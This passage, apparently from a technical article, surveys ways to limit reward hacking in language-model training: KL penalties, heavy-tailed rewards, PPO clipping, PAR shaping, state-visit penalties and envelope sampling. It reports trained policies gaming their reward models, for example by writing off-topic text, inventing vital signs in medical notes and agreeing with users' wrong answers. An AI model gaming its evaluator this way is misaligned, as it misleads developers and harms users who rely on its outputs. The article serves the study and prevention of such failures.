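where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the price of distance. The best policy for this objective depends on $\beta$ but not on the learning rate. If training follows the objective closely, a fast run and a slow run therefore end in the same place, though the fast run gets there first.

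In 2022 Gao and colleagues tried several penalties on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A penalty made that score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, so the proxy overstated the policy's quality by more. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

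Later results mostly fit the comparison with early stopping. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. The proxy reward fell, but a judge model chose the policy's answers more often, as we would expect if the weaker penalty had let the policy move past the point where its answers were best. In mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented much of the collapse in the larger model, though their gradient-norm penalty prevented more.

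A tight limit can also change what a policy learns. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among policies trained directly on preference pairs, those under tighter limits relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### How heavy tails defeat the charge

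A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy must move a long way to do much damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails if the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

Let $q(t)$ be the chance that an answer from the starting policy earns a reward above $t$. Now build a new policy that raises this chance to $c/t$ and otherwise leaves the relative frequencies of answers alone. Each answer it shifts into the tail gains roughly $t$ or more, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. When $t$ is large, the divergence is about

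$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, $q(t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so $-\log q(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, and dividing by $t$ takes the whole expression to zero. The table gives the divergence for $c=10$ with a heavy tail, $q(t)=1/t^3$, and a light tail, $q(t)=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New policy's answers above $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
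|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same large gain in average proxy reward while its divergence shrinks to almost nothing, and no value of $\beta$ rules this out. Nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the policy in the proof only fails to improve and does not get worse.

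The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. The starting policy passes a threshold of 1,000 once in a billion answers, so a run with 768 rollouts per update would need about 1.3 million updates on average to produce one such answer. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true reward might also improve.

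They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string in 1 percent of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain about 0.02 points on average. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

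Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true reward fall. The most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true reward and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

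A bounded reward removes the loophole in the proof. If no answer can earn more than 1, an exploit in one answer per thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average. But a bound can also misspecify the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers cap its reward. Beyond the cap, the size of a gain or loss doesn't affect the agent's reward.

### A limit on each update

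*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm in both of these language-model studies, limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. For each word-piece in a rollout, let $\rho$ be its new probability divided by its probability when the batch began, and let $A$ be its advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected that choice turned out. Training maximises the average of

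$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, a good choice earns no further credit in that batch once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A bad choice earns none once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

Clipping limits how fast a policy moves but not how far, because each batch starts from the policy the previous batch produced, so the changes compound. A word-piece with a probability of 0.1 percent can pass 50 percent after 35 batches, or after 66 with $\epsilon=0.1$.

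Clipping is also a looser limit than it seems, because it applies to each word-piece and not to the whole answer. Suppose an exploit consists of 20 word-pieces, each with a probability of 83 percent given the ones before it. The exploit then appears in about 2.4 percent of answers. If the probability of every piece rose by a fifth in one batch, the exploit would appear in nearly all answers. Real updates rarely move so many probabilities that far at once, but clipping would not discourage such an update.

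According to Gao and colleagues, PPO's clipping, which limits each update, also makes the divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. This indirect effect appears to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they do not know why. If so, moving slowly has some benefit beyond delaying over-optimisation. But they varied the model sizes, the amount of data and the KL penalty, not the clipping, so they did not test this.

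Clipping does not prevent reward hacking. Fu and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model using PPO with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$. After one pass through the data, the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model in only 0.4 percent of comparisons. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy from this kind of training wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens".

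On a second dataset, Fu and colleagues compared PPO with a similar method that has no clipping, and hacking began later without clipping. With the small Gemma model, it began after about 15,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for PPO. With a 9-billion-parameter version, performance collapsed after about 3,400 steps, compared with 2,600 for PPO. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hacked under PPO but not clearly under the other method. A plausible reason is that PPO had twice the learning rate in all three cases. For Llama, the lower rate may only have delayed hacking past the end of the run. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it suggests that clipping slows a policy less than lowering the learning rate does.

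### Less reward for going further

The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose changes the reward itself. Their method scores an answer from the policy and an answer from the starting model, then pays the policy

$$\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores. This is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer, so they call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR. The payment rises fastest at the start of training, when the two scores are about equal, and can never exceed 1.

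They recommend that rewards in general be bounded, grow quickly at first and then level off. To test the advice about growth, they tried a bounded function that grows slowly at first, $1/(1+e^{-3(z-3)})$, where $z$ is the policy's lead over the starting model. The table compares the two functions' rewards.

| Lead in score | PAR reward | Gain from one more point | Slow-start reward | Gain from one more point |
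|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

With the slow-start function, the policy improved less at first but still hacked its reward later in training. With PAR, it improved quickly and kept its high win rate. These results count against the idea that fast early improvement is dangerous in itself.

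However, the comparison is complicated because the slow-start function also gives far more reward than PAR for leads between 2 and 4 points, where the reward model is less trustworthy. The model's estimated preferences matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to about 80 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. PAR gives three-fifths of its possible gain below that point, while the slow-start function gives less than 1 percent. So the experiment may test where in training a policy learns quickly more than whether it does. A reward that rose slowly throughout would be a cleaner test.

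After one pass through the data, the policy trained with PAR won 71 percent of comparisons with the starting model, adjusted for length, while the policy trained with the unshaped reward won 0.1 percent. Another bound, which clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average, left the win rate at zero, perhaps because the average, and therefore the bound, rises as the policy exploits the reward model.

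PAR is more reliable at delaying hacking than at preventing it. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with GRPO, the win rate fell from 68 to 52 percent with the unshaped reward. With PAR it also fell, but only to about 62 percent.

### A charge for unfamiliar states

A policy can end up somewhere entirely new by changing very few of its actions. For example, a car's old policy might take a side road on 1 percent of trips, while a new policy always takes it but otherwise acts identically. If a trip has 1,000 steps, the two policies differ at one step, and the KL divergence between their actions averages 0.005 per step. Yet the car now spends nearly all its time in places it used to visit on 1 percent of trips.

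Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their theory starts from the idea that people choose a proxy because it goes together with what they want under ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *correlated* if it correlates positively ($r>0$) with the true reward across the states and actions of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for instance, high average speed goes with short commutes as long as people drive normally, but not when a car stops on the ramp.

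This definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the old and new visiting frequencies, the average error can rise by at most the square root of

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

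A proxy gain of $G$ therefore implies a true gain of at least

$$\frac{G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}.$$

For example, let $r=0.8$ and $G=1$. If $\chi^2=1.25$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41. If the same proxy gain takes a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.25. The formula does not include the number of updates, so this too limits how far the policy moves rather than how fast. $\chi^2$ is especially large when the new policy often visits places the base policy seldom went. In the side road example, $\chi^2$ is 99, while the KL divergence between the visiting frequencies is only 4.6.

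Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for moving away from a reference policy in traffic control, epidemic control, blood glucose control and a language model. Penalizing differences in how often the two policies visited each state gave better true rewards than penalizing differences in their actions. The researchers estimated the differences in visits with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

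A 2026 extension prepares for the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out that reward exactly and train the policy to do as well as possible under it. Their bound recognises that some movement is needed to earn the proxy gain at all, and charges only for the rest:

$$rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

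In the first example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.5. The table compares the robust method with the original penalty. A score of 0 means no change from the base policy.

| Task | True reward, original | True reward, robust | Worst case, original | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
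| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The original penalty did not prevent reward hacking in this version of the epidemic test, since the true reward ended below the base policy's. The robust method did better there but earned less in the other two tasks. The huge worst-case losses occur under hypothetical rewards, when a policy visits states that the base policy almost never reached. A correlation measured under the base policy provides very little information about those states.

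### Finding the faults first

The methods so far leave the evaluator's mistakes in place and discourage the policy from reaching them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes *envelope sampling*, which uses a small number of expert judgements to correct the evaluator before the main training run. The hard part is deciding which answers the experts should see. If a judge model overrates a kind of answer that appears once in a thousand, a sample of ordinary answers will probably miss it.

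The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge, so that it drifts towards whatever the judge overrates.
2. Draw answers from the copy and discard some of them at random, keeping rarer answers more often.
3. Have experts score the answers that remain.
4. Use those scores to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its instructions.
5. Return to the original model and train it against the corrected judge.

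The discarding in step 2 matters when the judge has several faults. The copy may favour the exploit the judge rewards most so strongly that the others hardly appear. The *envelope* gives each answer a weight equal to the highest probability that answer could reach after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the final policy falls short of the best attainable one by at most

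$$\frac{C\,V}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the price of KL divergence, as before, and $V$ is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution that supplied the labelled answers. $C$ is the largest factor by which any plausible trained policy favours an answer compared with that distribution. If an exploit could fill half of a policy's output but makes up 0.1 percent of the labelling distribution, $C$ is at least 500. If it makes up 10 percent, that exploit contributes only a factor of 5. The envelope makes the worst possible $C$ as small as it can be.

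The test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians and scored eight notes for each version of the correction. The table shows the results after 128 updates.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
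|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality hardly rose above its starting level. Both trained models wrote more complete notes, which the judge rewarded.

In a second test, a larger Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time before optimisation against the judge and 37.7 percent after. The error rate was still above 33 percent with 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1 percent with 256 labels from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimised policy exactly, so this result isolates the effect of the choice of labels from the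 other effects of training.

The method uses over-optimisation to search for faults in the judge. The copy in step 1 should exploit the judge thoroughly, and a fast learner would do that more efficiently. This harms no one if developers then discard the copy. The guarantee depends on the true reward being fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually cannot check. If the experts also overlook a fault, it will remain in the corrected judge.

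### What the limits cost

A smaller learning rate or tighter clipping slows learning of the intended task as well as exploitation, but it gives people more time to fix the proxy before an exploit spreads. A KL penalty gives them less time, because the policy can quickly approach the limit the penalty sets. Deng and colleagues changed the order of the problems, which delayed hacking without making the model less accurate.

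Limits on distance can lower the best result. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every drop in the true reward but gave up part of that reward. Fu and colleagues report that PAR has little effect on the best policy reached during a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no sustained hacking even without PAR, and its final win rate under GRPO was 81 percent with PAR and 84 percent without it.

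Choosing the strength of a limit is harder, because the right setting depends on an objective that designers cannot fully measure. Liu and colleagues used their robust method to train policies on the traffic task, one for each of nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the policies for 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy on the true reward. The other seven did worse than the base policy, which shows that training with a badly set safeguard can be worse than not training.

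They chose 0.3 from the nine by comparing worst-case reward, which requires no true rewards. The same rule worked less well on blood glucose, where it led to 0.9 although 0.8 gave a clearly better true reward. Designers could instead estimate the correlation from a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but someone would then have to supply true rewards for that sample.

PAR gives designers a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside measurement. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a designer could have stopped there. But the signal is only as reliable as the reward model. With Llama 3.1 under GRPO, the reward model's scores kept rising while the win rate fell, and the decline showed up only in the outside judge's evaluations.
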